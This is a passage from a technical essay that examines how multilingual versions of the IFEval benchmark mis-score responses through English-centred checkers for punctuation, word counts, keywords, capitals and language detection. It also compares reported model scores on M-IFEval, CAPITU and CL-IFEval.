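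A response 10% over the limit gets 0.8, one 20% over gets 0.2, and one 23% over gets 0. Liu and colleagues call the average of these partial scores the loose score. It is unrelated to IFEval's loose score, which is based on checking trimmed versions of a response. Their strict score counts anything below 1 as 0, so miscounting by one word can still change the result. An error as large as the one in the Hindi sentence would make both scores wrong.

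### Sentences, commas and quotation marks

Punctuation differs between languages more than it seems to on the page, because marks that look alike are often different characters to a program.

| Language | Ends a statement | Comma | Usual quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | . | , | "…" |
| French | . | , | «…» |
| Hindi | । | , | "…" |
| Urdu | ۔ | ، | "…" |
| Chinese | 。 | ， | “…” |
| Japanese | 。 | 、 | 「…」 |
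| Armenian | ։ | , | «…» |

Punkt, the sentence splitter in IFEval, recognises only the English full stop, question mark and exclamation mark as sentence endings. Hindi uses the English question mark but ends statements with a danda (।). If a Hindi response has eight statements and two questions, with the questions in the middle, Punkt splits it only after the questions and counts three sentences instead of ten. Punkt counts a Chinese response that uses full-width punctuation (。？！) as one sentence, however long it is.

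Abbreviations can cause problems too, even in languages that end sentences with an ordinary full stop. According to the splitter's documentation, NLTK's *Punkt Sentence Tokenizer*, Punkt has to be trained on a large amount of text in the target language before use, partly to identify abbreviations. Training on English gives no basis for treating the Hindi डॉ. ("Dr.") as an abbreviation. With English settings, Punkt is therefore likely to end a sentence after डॉ. and miss the danda at the real end.

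Jayakumar and colleagues use the Indic NLP Library to split text into sentences as well as words. Liu and colleagues list the sentence endings for each group of scripts, including East Asian and Indic ones. A list doesn't help with Thai, which normally ends a sentence with a space instead of a punctuation mark. Since Thai also uses spaces inside sentences, the checking code has to use a trained splitter, which makes some mistakes, or the instruction has to be dropped.

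IFEval's no-comma checker looks only for the English comma. A response can contain any number of Japanese, full-width Chinese or Arabic commas and still pass, so responses in these languages will hardly ever fail. Liu and colleagues also search for the regional forms. They deduct 0.03 times the square of the number of commas from a score of 1, so three commas give 0.73 and six give zero.

Quotation marks cause the opposite error. IFEval's checker requires a straight double quotation mark (") at each end of the response, so a French response in guillemets («…») or a Japanese one in corner brackets (「…」) fails even though it uses the normal quotation marks of its language. Curly quotation marks also fail in every language, including English. If a benchmark ignores local punctuation, its scores will be too high for "use no commas" and too low for "put the response in quotation marks".

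An example in Zeng and colleagues' paper may be a false rejection of this kind. A Spanish prompt asks the model to rewrite a sentence and put the whole answer in double quotation marks. The paper marks responses from LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrong for not enclosing the answer in quotes, but both responses, as printed, begin and end with double quotation marks. If the models used curly ones, the English checker would reject both responses. The models may also have written something outside the quotation marks that the paper leaves out, in which case the rejections are correct.

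### Numbers and fixed phrases

Python has a pattern, `\d`, that matches the decimal digits of any script, so it accepts the Bengali ১ as well as 1. Programmers often write `[0-9]` instead, which accepts only the digits 0 to 9. The two are interchangeable in English, so nobody would notice the difference before testing another language. Neither pattern matches Chinese numerals such as 一 ("one"). Models may well use local digits if the prompt does. In one of the Hindi translations that Jayakumar and colleagues print, the translation program turned the year 2000 into २००० and the 8 in "8 times" into ८. Liu and colleagues allow for Bengali numerals in their rules.

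The checking code also has to allow for differences in word order. IFEval has an instruction to divide a response into sections and mark the start of each one, for example with "Section 1". The checker looks for the marker word followed by a number, but in Chinese the number goes in the middle of the phrase (第1节), and in Hungarian it goes first ("1. szakasz"). A model that labels its sections in normal Chinese or Hungarian will fail the check unless somebody rewrites the search pattern.

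Some English phrases are in the checking code itself, so translating the prompts and their records doesn't change them. For the instruction to choose one of a fixed set of answers, the code contains the options "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." and "My answer is maybe." If a team leaves these in English, the Spanish response "Mi respuesta es sí." fails even though it follows the translated prompt.

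Zeng and colleagues list four parts of the code that they adapted: section markers, fixed answers, punctuation and the language check. Valero and colleagues don't list their changes to the code for Basque, Catalan, Spanish and Galician. All four languages use the Latin alphabet and put spaces between words, so their counts need little repair, and English phrases in the code probably took more work. For M-IFEval, Dussolle and colleagues had a native speaker of each language write a checking function for every instruction. This takes longer, but a native speaker is likely to notice a rule that makes no sense in the language.

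### Keywords

IFEval checks for a required keyword by searching for the exact string. This suits English nouns, which usually have two forms, such as "cat" and "cats", with the longer containing the shorter. A Finnish noun has about fifteen cases in both singular and plural, and the stem itself can change. The word for street is "katu", but "on the street" is "kadulla". In Turkish, "kitap" (book) becomes "kitabı" when it is the object of a verb. The search finds "kitap" in the plural "kitaplar" but not in "kitabı", so a Turkish response can mention the book repeatedly and still fail the check.

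The rejection is correct if the prompt asks for the word "kitap" exactly as written, but if it only asks the model to mention the word, most Turkish readers would accept any form of it. This difference rarely matters in English, so the English prompts don't need to be clear about it.

Forbidden words raise a different problem, because IFEval looks for them only as whole words. The code finds the edges of a word with `\b`, which matches the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other kind of character, or the start or end of the text. This works well in English but not in several other languages:

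- Arabic attaches "the" to the front of the noun. If the forbidden word is كتاب (book), the checker doesn't find it in الكتاب (the book), because a letter comes directly before it.
- Chinese has no spaces, so most words have letters on both sides. If the forbidden word is 今天 (today), the checker misses it in 我今天很忙 (I'm busy today).
- In Hindi, a vowel sign doesn't count as a letter. The word नदी (river) ends in one. The space after it isn't a letter either, so the checker finds no edge there and never catches the word.

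All three are false acceptances, but the checker also produces false rejections in Hindi. If the forbidden word is कल (yesterday or tomorrow), the checker finds a match in कला (art) because it treats the vowel sign at the end as the edge of a word. It therefore rejects a response that uses कला even if the response never uses कल.

This could affect one of the main findings of IndicIFEval, that models are good at avoiding keywords and much worse at including them. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that models can suppress a concept but struggle to produce the precise form of a word. The code changes they describe concern words, sentences and paragraphs. If the rule for forbidden words stayed the same, responses passed whenever the forbidden word ended in a vowel sign, even if they contained it. The finding may well be right, since avoiding a word is probably easier than including it, but the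 old rule would exaggerate the difference.

Liu and colleagues match keywords in four ways, depending on the language. They allow for plurals in languages such as English, French and Italian, for repetition in Malay, Filipino and Indonesian (where "buku-buku" is the plural of "buku", book), and for suffixes in Bengali and Hindi. All other languages go into a fourth group. Their examples don't include Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but has many endings besides the plural, or Zulu, which changes the start of the noun ("umuntu" is a person and "abantu" are people).

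Accepting more forms of a word removes some errors and adds others. MAXIFE counts "cats" as a use of "cat", so if the instruction is to use "cat" exactly three times, a response that uses "cat" three times and "cats" once loses a tenth of a point. A loose suffix rule in Hindi could again treat कला as a form of कल. A program that reduces each word to its dictionary form would be more accurate, but such programs also make mistakes, and many low-resource languages don't have a good one.

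### Accented letters

Unicode can store é as one character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two forms look identical on the screen, but Python treats them as different strings. If the keyword in the record is stored one way and the same word in the response the other way, the checker won't find it. The separate accent also affects word counts by splitting "réseau" (network) into two words.

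The checking code should convert the keyword and the response to the same Unicode form before comparing them, which takes one line of code. This helps with Hindi and Bengali as well as European accents, because the Hindi letter ड़ and the Bengali letter য় each have two encodings, and both turn up in ordinary text. Conversion doesn't fix the Yoruba word counts, because the letters involved have no single-character form.

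Liu and colleagues normalise accents and special characters when they check whether a response's first and last sentences are the same. If normalising means removing accents, it does little harm here because both sentences come from the same response. Removing accents would be a mistake when checking for keywords, since French words such as "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) differ only in their accents.

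Instructions about single letters cause a further problem in other scripts. A response in Arabic can't use the letter "c" 60 times unless it includes Latin letters, and one written only in Arabic script always satisfies an instruction to use "c" fewer than three times. Zeng and colleagues list the frequency of Latin letters among the places where their translations tended to fail.

### Capital letters

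IFEval has three instructions about letter case: write everything in capitals, write everything in lower case, and use a given number of words in all capitals. For the first two, the checker also requires langdetect to identify the response as English, so a French response entirely in capitals fails unless somebody changes the required language in the code. Dussolle and colleagues report high scores for both instructions in French and Spanish, so they must have dealt with this in their code.

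Many scripts have no capitals, including those of Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. Python's test for capitals requires at least one letter that has upper and lower case forms, and every such letter must be a capital. A Chinese response without Latin letters therefore fails this test, and it fails the test for lower case too. For the instruction about the number of words in capitals, the result depends on the prompt. A response in Arabic letters has no such words, so it fails if the prompt asks for at least three and passes if the prompt asks for fewer than three.

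M-IFEval omits all three letter-case instructions from its Japanese part. IndicIFEval keeps its letter-case prompts but requires the answer in English, and Marco-Bench-MIF changes the requirements in its letter-case prompts for languages such as Chinese.

Chinese and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, as Zeng and colleagues say in their paper, but they still report scores for case instructions in both languages. They write that all models do 12–15% worse in Arabic than in Chinese, and they interpret this as a weakness in how models handle different scripts. The gap therefore can't come from how well models capitalize the two languages.

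Several other explanations are possible. If Zeng and colleagues replaced the instructions with something else, and the Arabic replacements differ from the Chinese ones, the two scores come from different tests. If the prompts ask for an answer in English, the scores partly measure how often a model switches to English after an Arabic or Chinese prompt. The code could also be responsible. If it no longer requires English but still uses Python's test for capitals, a Chinese response whose only Latin letters are "AI" would pass, while an Arabic response written entirely in Arabic letters would fail.

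The drop is also suspiciously uniform across models as different as Qwen2-7B and GPT-4o, even though the models' gaps between Arabic and Chinese vary widely on other types of instruction. A real weakness would probably be larger in some models than in others. If some of the Arabic items were impossible to pass, every model would lose about the same amount. So the 12–15% figure isn't good evidence about the models.

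Greek has both capital and small letters, but Zeng and colleagues give it as an example of a script where capitalization doesn't apply. If they changed the Greek prompts for that reason, they dropped a capitalization test that would have worked.

Comparisons that ignore capitals can also go wrong in Turkish, where the capital of ı (without a dot) is I and the capital of i is İ. Python lower-cases I to i, as in English, so it converts "IŞIK" (light) to "işik" instead of "ışık". IFEval's closing-phrase checker compares lower-cased text, so it could fail a Turkish response that ends with the right phrase in capitals.

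### Identifying the language

The langdetect library covers 55 languages, including most large ones, but it leaves out some that multilingual benchmarks add, such as Malay, Kazakh and Yoruba in Marco-Bench-MIF, and Assamese, Odia and Sanskrit in IndicIFEval. It also leaves out Basque and Galician, so Valero and colleagues couldn't have made the capitals check work in Basque just by replacing "English" with "Basque" in the code.

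Langdetect's result for an unsupported language depends on the language's script. Langdetect compares short sequences of letters with a profile of each language it supports. Malay looks much like Indonesian, so langdetect will usually label it Indonesian, and a correct Malay answer will fail. Assamese uses nearly the same letters as Bengali, so an Assamese answer to a request for Bengali is likely to pass. Odia has its own script, which is in none of the profiles, so langdetect should have nothing to compare when a response is entirely in Odia. IFEval's code records a pass in that case, even if the instruction, written in Odia, was to answer in German.

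The langdetect library covers Chinese, but labels it "zh-cn" for simplified characters or "zh-tw" for traditional ones. If the record contains only "zh", no response can match it.

The language of a short response is harder to identify because the response contains fewer letter sequences. Langdetect also samples at random, so a short or ambiguous text can get different labels on different runs unless the programmer fixes the random seed (the number that determines the samples). IFEval's other checkers always return the same result for the same response.

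Responses in more than one language pose a different problem. Jayakumar and colleagues noticed that when an English prompt asks for another language, Gemma models often add translations or transliterations in brackets to help the reader. These responses fail the language check, which is correct if the prompt allows no other language. But a checker that assigns one language to the whole text will usually pass a response with a few bracketed words, and may fail one with a bracketed translation of every sentence.

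Liu and colleagues use an LLM judge to check instructions about mixing languages. One instruction requires at least three languages in the same response, which a single language label can't show. An LLM judge can handle such cases, but its verdict depends on how well it understands each language.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Most of the errors described so far were found by reading the rules and working out what they do to a given text. This shows the direction of an error but not how common it is. To measure the error rate in each language, people have to judge the same responses as the checking code.

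The human reviews in two of the benchmarks didn't test the rule-based checkers. The annotators for IndicIFEval judged whether the prompts made sense and stated their instructions clearly, not whether the verdicts on responses were correct. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones on 100 sampled instructions in each of English, Malay and Zulu, but the automatic scores came from their LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the averages over five models.

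| Language | Human score | LLM judge's score | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.2% | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| Malay | 84.8% | 80.8% | 95.2% |
| Zulu | 71.7% | 67.2% | 94.6% |

The consistency figures don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is about as accurate in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language, the reported consistency is the lower of the two scores divided by the higher. For GPT-4o in English, for example, the human score is 95.3% and the judge's is 96.4%, and the paper reports a consistency of 98.9%, which is 95.3 ÷ 96.4. This compares the two averages, not the verdicts on individual responses. If the people and the judge each passed 90 of 100 responses, the consistency would be 100%, even if they disagreed about 20 of the responses.

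On average, the judge was stricter than the people by 2.4 points in English, 4.0 in Malay and 4.5 in Zulu. This difference between languages could be chance, since there were only 100 instructions per language. If it's real, the judge makes the gap between English and Zulu scores look about two points larger than it is.

A similar test of the rule-based checkers would have to compare verdicts one by one and count false rejections and false acceptances separately, since the two can cancel out in an average. It would also need enough responses for each type of instruction, because a checker may be almost perfect for JSON and useless for word counts in the same language. If native speakers labelled 200 verdicts and found 5% wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

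## Instructions that exist only in some languages

A translated IFEval tests only instructions first written for English, even if its prompts are accurate and its checkers have been repaired. English has one alphabet, very few accents and a single word for "you", so a translated benchmark doesn't test whether a model can write Japanese in a script that a five-year-old can read, address a French friend as "tu", or open a Spanish question with "¿". People who use these languages expect such things, and a short program can check many of them.

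Language-specific instructions, which have meaning only in some languages, have to come from people who know the language. Adapting English instructions doesn't produce them. For instance, Zeng and colleagues recommend adapting "use the passive voice in your response" for Japanese and Turkish, whose passives differ from the English one. This corrects an instruction that came from English but doesn't add any that originated in Japanese or Turkish.

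### M-IFEval's design

Dussolle and colleagues chose French, Japanese and Spanish for M-IFEval because their team had a native speaker of each. Each speaker led the work on one language and listed new instructions for it. The new instructions had to test control of a feature particular to the language, such as its accents or scripts, and be easy for a native speaker.

The Japanese instructions involve the writing system, which mixes three scripts. Kanji are characters of Chinese origin, hiragana spells grammatical endings and many native words, and katakana is mostly for foreign words and names. Furigana are small hiragana that show how to read a kanji. In plain text, writers usually put furigana in brackets after the kanji, as in 漢字(かんじ).

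| Language | Instructions about letters and scripts | Other new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Use ñ a set number of times; use ü a set number of times; use at least or at most a set number of accented words | Include a question; include an exclamation |
| French | Avoid œ or ç; use no accents; add the missing accents to a given text | Address the reader directly and informally; use no digits |
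| Japanese | Use no katakana; use no hiragana; use only katakana; use only hiragana; use at least or at most a set number of kanji; put furigana after all kanji; write all numbers in kanji | Keep to a number of characters; give a numbered list of a set length; end a set number of sentences with a noun; end every sentence the same way; use no Japanese full stops |

A few of these 22 instructions are new but not specific to the language. "Use no digits" and the numbered list would work just as well in English.

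The language leads had a language model generate example prompts, then selected and edited them by hand. They also entered the checkers' settings by hand. The final sets have 235 prompts in French, 172 in Japanese and 115 in Spanish. Some prompts contain two or three instructions, so the sets have 345, 226 and 137 instructions respectively. The three sets aren't parallel, and the language-specific prompts couldn't have been made parallel, because an instruction like "use no katakana" has no Spanish version.

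### What eight models scored

Dussolle and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, three Claude models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Newer models have replaced all eight. The table gives strict scores in per cent. The paper doesn't label them as prompt-level or instruction-level, but they are consistent with instruction-level accuracy, since o1's 92.7% in Spanish is 127 of 137 instructions.

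| Model | English IFEval | Spanish, all | French, all | Japanese, all | Spanish-specific | French-specific | Japanese-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 96.1 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus | 87.3 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 62.5 | 90.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 66.7 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| o1 Mini | 83.9 | 92.0 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 50.0 |
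| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 70.4 | 58.3 | 80.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 65.9 | 54.2 | 78.4 | 54.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 77.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 80.4 | 52.3 |

Every model did worst in Japanese, partly because language-specific instructions make up 39% of the Japanese set, compared with 18% of the Spanish and 15% of the French. On the instructions that M-IFEval shares with IFEval, the eight models averaged 93% in Spanish, 87% in French and 79% in Japanese. On the language-specific ones, they averaged 62% in Spanish, 82% in French and 57% in Japanese. Japanese is still lowest on the shared instructions, but by a smaller margin than in the overall scores.

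Dussolle and colleagues conclude that no single model is best in every language. On strict scores, GPT-4o led in English, o1 in Spanish and French, and Sonnet in Japanese. But on the loose scores in the paper's appendix, Sonnet came first in English, French and Japanese and tied with o1 in Spanish. Its English score rose from 88.1% to 93.0% when the scoring code could remove an opening line, a closing line or asterisks. The strict winners may therefore differ more because of how models format their answers than because of the languages they know.

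The paper also suggests that Sonnet may have trained on more Japanese text than o1, and o1 on more Spanish and French. This explanation fits poorly with the results on the shared instructions, where o1 beat Sonnet in Japanese by 84.8% to 81.2%. Sonnet's lead in Japanese came entirely from the Japanese-specific instructions.

The ten instruction types with the lowest average scores were all language-specific. The next table compares some of them with easier ones. Its pass counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover all eight models.

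| Instruction | Language | Prompts | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ñ an exact number of times | Spanish | 4 | 0 of 32 | 0.0% |
| Use no katakana | Japanese | 7 | 8 of 56 | 14.3% |
| Put furigana after all kanji | Japanese | 12 | 14 of 96 | 14.6% |
| Use ü an exact number of times | Spanish | 4 | 5 of 32 | 15.6% |
| End every sentence the same way | Japanese | 7 | 19 of 56 | 33.9% |
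| Use only hiragana | Japanese | 7 | 27 of 56 | 48.2% |
| Avoid œ or ç | French | 11 | 53 of 88 | 60.2% |
| Use no accents | French | 10 | 51 of 80 | 63.8% |
| Address the reader informally | French | 11 | 80 of 88 | 90.9% |
| Use no Japanese full stops | Japanese | 7 | 52 of 56 | 92.9% |
| Add the missing accents | French | 7 | 55 of 56 | 98.2% |
| Include a question | Spanish | 4 | 32 of 32 | 100.0% |
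| Use no digits | French | 12 | 96 of 96 | 100.0% |

The 0% for ñ is based on only four prompts. The Spanish-specific score is based on 24 instructions, so a single verdict changes a model's score by 4.2 points. The low Spanish average is mostly due to the eight ñ and ü prompts. Without them, the models averaged 89% on the Spanish-specific instructions instead of 62%.

### Five accented words or six

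Whether a response passes can depend on the counting rule. In one failure printed in the paper, a Spanish prompt asks about the effect of recommendation algorithms on streaming platforms. The response must be all in lower case, include an exclamation and have no more than five words with an accent. Qwen's response has six: "recomendación", "retención", "cómo" (twice), "navegaríamos" and "océano". It exceeds the limit only if the repeated "cómo" is counted.

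The paper counts the response as a failure because it "contains 5 words with accents, one more than the instruction required". This explanation can't be right as written, since the prompt allows five.

| What the checker counts | Count | Limit of "no more than 5" | Limit of "fewer than 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accented word | 6 | fail | fail |
| Different accented words | 5 | pass | fail |

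The simplest explanation is that the checker counted six and the "5" in the paper is a mistake. The other possibility is that it counted five different words and applied a limit of "fewer than 5". The accent checker may offer only "less than" and "at least", as IFEval's word-limit checker does. If so, a person entering "no more than 5" has to set the limit to 6 and could easily type 5 instead.

Most readers would probably count every accented word, as they would for a word limit, and agree that the response fails. But the prompt doesn't rule out the other reading. If the response had passed, Qwen's Spanish-specific score would have risen from 54.2% to 58.3%, level with GPT-4o's.

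The same response includes the exclamation "es fascinante cómo funcionan!" without the opening "¡" that Spanish requires. Dussolle and colleagues describe this instruction as a test of grammatically correct exclamation marks, yet only one of the 32 responses failed it. Either this response was the one that failed, or the checker accepts a closing mark alone.

### Why letters and scripts are hard

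Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A model may receive "años" (years) as one token, represented by a number that doesn't show that the word contains an ñ. Dussolle and colleagues suspect that this is why models struggle with instructions about characters and scripts. They propose testing this explanation with a model that reads text as individual bytes.

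Tokenization could well explain why models fail to produce exact counts of ñ. In one printed example, a prompt about mobile technology requires nine words containing ñ. The response from o1, about 90 words long, contains only two, "años" and "desempeñado". A Spanish speaker could reach nine with words such as "señal" (signal), "contraseña" (password), "diseño" (design) and "compañía" (company), but would have to plan the text around them and keep count.

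The paper contrasts these failures with high English scores on similar tasks, such as using the letter c at least 60 times. However, a minimum is easier to meet than an exact number, because a model can reach it by writing more. About 3% of the letters in English text are c, so roughly 450 words of ordinary prose will contain 60 of them. The same difference appears in Spanish, where models passed 80% of the instructions to use at least or at most a given number of accented words.

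Tokens are a weaker explanation for the French results. Models followed 98% of the instructions to add missing accents, but only 64% of the instructions to write without accents. Both tasks require knowing which letters take an accent, but adding accents produces normal French, while leaving them out goes against nearly everything the model has learned to write. In the paper's example, o1 Mini correctly left the accents out of "mysteres", "energie" and "theorie", but kept the one in "entouré".

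The requests may also be unnatural. Dussolle and colleagues concede this for some verifiable instructions, such as asking for a paragraph with exactly nine j's. They reply that such tests may still reveal weaknesses that affect realistic tasks. A low score on a request nobody makes would matter little to users, and the "no katakana" prompts seem to have this problem. One of them asks for an introduction to an instrument from traditional African music, but "Africa" is normally written in katakana in Japanese. Dussolle and colleagues point out that a kanji spelling exists (阿弗利加), but it is old-fashioned. A writer could also spell the word in hiragana, which would look childish. o1 used hiragana for the name of the drum, the djembe, but left "Africa", "Mali", "Guinea", "rhythm" and "communication" in katakana.

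Models also fail on requests that people do make. One prompt is a request for a love letter, written only in hiragana, to a boy called Ken at the writer's kindergarten. Japanese children learn hiragana first, so a child that age would write the letter this way. Claude Haiku used kanji throughout. Furigana are also common in children's books and textbooks for learners, but models passed only 15% of the furigana instructions.

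These instructions are difficult partly because they give a model many chances to fail. A response with 40 kanji words needs 40 readings, and a model that omits even one fails the instruction. If a model adds each reading with 95% probability, independently of the others, it adds all 40 only 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). A model that scores 15% may therefore be adding nearly all the furigana. A Japanese publisher would still have to check every page, but filling in a few missing readings is much less work than adding them all by hand.

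The checker may also be too strict. Some writers put the reading after the kanji alone, as in 食(た)べる ("to eat"), and others put it after the whole word, as in 食べる(たべる). A checker that requires a bracket directly after each kanji would reject the second form.

The failures have more than one cause. Tokenization is a plausible reason models miss exact letter counts. With accents and scripts, models seem to fail mainly because they return to normal spelling at some point in a long response.

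### Newer models on the Japanese prompts

Later results for the Japanese part of M-IFEval are not broken down by type of instruction. The researchers who develop Swallow, a family of Japanese language models, added the Japanese part to their public leaderboard in August 2025. Their report describes GPT-5's score on each of six Japanese tasks, including this one, as "approaching 1.0". That description is loose, since GPT-5 averaged 0.891 on the other five, but it suggests a large improvement on the original paper's best score of 77%.

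A model can still have the old weaknesses and get a high overall score. If it failed every "no katakana" and furigana instruction but followed all the others, it would score 207 of 226, or 92%.

M-IFEval still has some use for ranking models. In May 2026 the Swallow Project began counting the M-IFEval prompts in each model's average. In the same update it dropped a Japanese mathematics test because its scores had reached the ceiling, and added results for newer models such as GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

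### Word endings in Brazilian Portuguese

More detailed results for recent models come from a Portuguese benchmark. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CAPITU*, wrote 59 types of verifiable instruction for Brazilian Portuguese. Most of them, such as word counts, bullet lists and forbidden words, would work in many languages. The most distinctive are eight rules about word endings:

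- *-inho* and *-inha*, which form diminutives ("casa" is a house, "casinha" a little house)
- *-ando*, *-endo* and *-indo*, which work like the English "-ing"
- *-mente*, which works like "-ly"
- *-ão* and *-ões*, which end many nouns

An instruction may set a minimum or maximum number of words with one of these endings, or forbid the ending. Other instructions use fixed lists of Portuguese pronouns and linking words.

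The checkers test only spelling. The Portuguese words "vinho" (wine), "caminho" (path) and "minha" (my) count because they end in *-inho* or *-inha*, although none is a diminutive. These verdicts are correct because the prompts require words with a given ending. But a model can pass without using the diminutive, even though the endings were chosen because they form diminutives.

Bonás and colleagues built the prompts from templates, without a language model. Each prompt is about one of eight Brazilian novels, such as Machado de Assis's *Dom Casmurro*, and asks for something like a review or a letter to a reading club. Of the 200 single-turn prompts, 70 are easy and have one instruction each, 70 are medium and have two, and 60 are hard and have three or four. There are also 100 conversations of three turns each, and every turn adds a new instruction.

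The table shows results in per cent for some of the 18 models on the single prompts. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the task in writing before answering.

| Model | All prompts, strict | All prompts, loose | Hard prompts, strict | Word-ending instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
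| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 92.5 | 95.5 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 73.3 | 88.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 79.5 | 84.5 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5 | 84.0 | 46.7 | 65.7 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also process text as tokens, but they followed all 70 word-ending instructions (last column). Qwen3 235B followed 67% of them without reasoning and 84% with it. Models can apparently overcome much of the difficulty when they can write a draft and check it. The word-ending test is still easier than counting ñ, because an ending such as *-mente* may be its own token and the instructions set minimums and maximums instead of exact numbers.

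Many models without reasoning broke the limits. Qwen3 235B used eight words ending in *-ando*, *-endo* or *-indo* in a review of the novel *Iracema*, when the instruction allowed at most four. Such forms are normal in Portuguese literary criticism, so here too the model had to avoid its usual style. All models together averaged 80% on this limit and 68% on the minimum number of words ending in *-inho* or *-inha*.

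The lowest average was 21%, for writing an exact number of words, an instruction that isn't specific to Portuguese. That average may come from a single prompt. The three lowest averages (21.1%, 31.6% and 47.4%) match 4/19, 6/19 and 9/19, as they would if each instruction type had one prompt and 19 models answered it, although the paper lists 18 models.

Sabiazinho-4, a Portuguese-focused model, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one point, or two prompts out of 200, and Bonás and colleagues conclude from this that specialising in Portuguese helps. On word endings its lead is one instruction out of 70, and on the loose score Sonnet is six points ahead. Seven of the nine researchers work at Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiazinho-4. Their checkers and data are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

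Formatting also interferes with instructions about letters. One prompt asks for exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU" (sky). Claude Haiku 4.5 misspelled "Entidade" as "Éntidade" to get the accent, but failed because it put a heading at the top, which made the first character a # sign. The prompt is faulty too, since the first letters of eight lines can't spell a three-letter word unless the checker ignores the last five.

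Unlike most of these benchmarks, CAPITU comes with a human check of its rule-based verdicts. One person judged 100 of them without seeing the program's decision, and agreed with 92. The other eight were all false rejections:

- In five cases, the checker required a minimum number of bullet points that the prompt never mentioned.
- In two, the checker mistook "nos" for a first-person pronoun. The word can mean "us", but in "nos momentos" it means "in the".
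- In one, the list of linking words was incomplete.

The sample contained 47 failures, so 17% of the reported failures were wrong. Bonás and colleagues estimate that fixing these errors would raise most models' scores by one or two points. They also describe the published scores as lower bounds, because none of the 53 passes was wrong. This is slightly overstated, since 53 passes are too few to rule out a false acceptance rate of a few per cent.

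### Rules for Chinese

*MM-IFEval-Pro*, the Chinese and English benchmark with images, has English-only instructions such as writing everything in capitals and capitalising the first letter of every word. Its Chinese-only instructions concern characters and punctuation.

Instructions that exist in both languages have a separate checker for each. The Chinese length checker counts characters and treats a run of digits as one character, so 2026年 ("the year 2026") has a length of two. Chinese prompts also state their length limits in characters. In one, the model must write a humorous post about a crowded supermarket in four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each.

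The benchmark has 1,279 test items with an average of three instructions each. Before any training on similar material, Qwen3-VL-8B followed 79.0% of the instructions in an average Chinese item and 78.6% in an average English one. InternVL3.5-8B followed 66.3% and 63.9%, respectively. These scores combine shared and language-specific instructions, so they don't measure how well either model follows the Chinese-only instructions.

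## When the prompt and the answer are in different languages

When a user writes to a model in Zulu and expects an answer in Zulu, the model has to understand the instruction, write in Zulu, and meet a constraint such as a word limit. A translated benchmark tests all three abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one is missing. If the model has trouble reading Zulu, a user who knows English can write the prompt in English and still get a Zulu answer, but rewording the prompt won't help much if the model can't write Zulu.

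### CL-IFEval changes both languages together

*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* introduces CL-IFEval (Cross-Lingual IFEval). Despite the name, its prompts are ordinary translations. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian translated IFEval into five languages with Google Translate and had at least two native speakers of each language check the results. They dropped prompts that can't work in scripts without capital letters, leaving 371 of the 541. The table gives strict prompt-level accuracy, in per cent, for six models that anyone can download.

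| Model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 61.5 | 56.6 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.2 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 22.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.9 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 49.9 | 18.1 |
| Aya 23 35B | 67.1 | 48.8 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.1 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 12.4 |

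Qwen3-8B scores 70 points lower in Yoruba than in English. A Yoruba prompt normally calls for a Yoruba answer, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from reading Yoruba and how much from writing it.

Some of the drop may not come from the models. Zeng and colleagues tested three of the same models (Gemma 2 9B and the two Aya models) on Marco-Bench-MIF, and the models scored only one or two points lower in French than in English. On CL-IFEval, the average of the four accuracies for these models is 16 to 21 points lower in French.

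A likely reason is that only the prompts were translated, since the guidelines for CL-IFEval's reviewers describe the prompt as the only part of an item that differs from the English. If that is right, the checkers' records still contain English keywords and closing phrases, and every model would lose points in every language but English.

Mismatched records probably don't explain all the failures in Yoruba. Every model whose results the paper breaks down by category failed all the Yoruba instructions about how a response starts and ends. One of those instructions is to put the response in quotation marks, which involves no keyword.

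### Changing one language at a time

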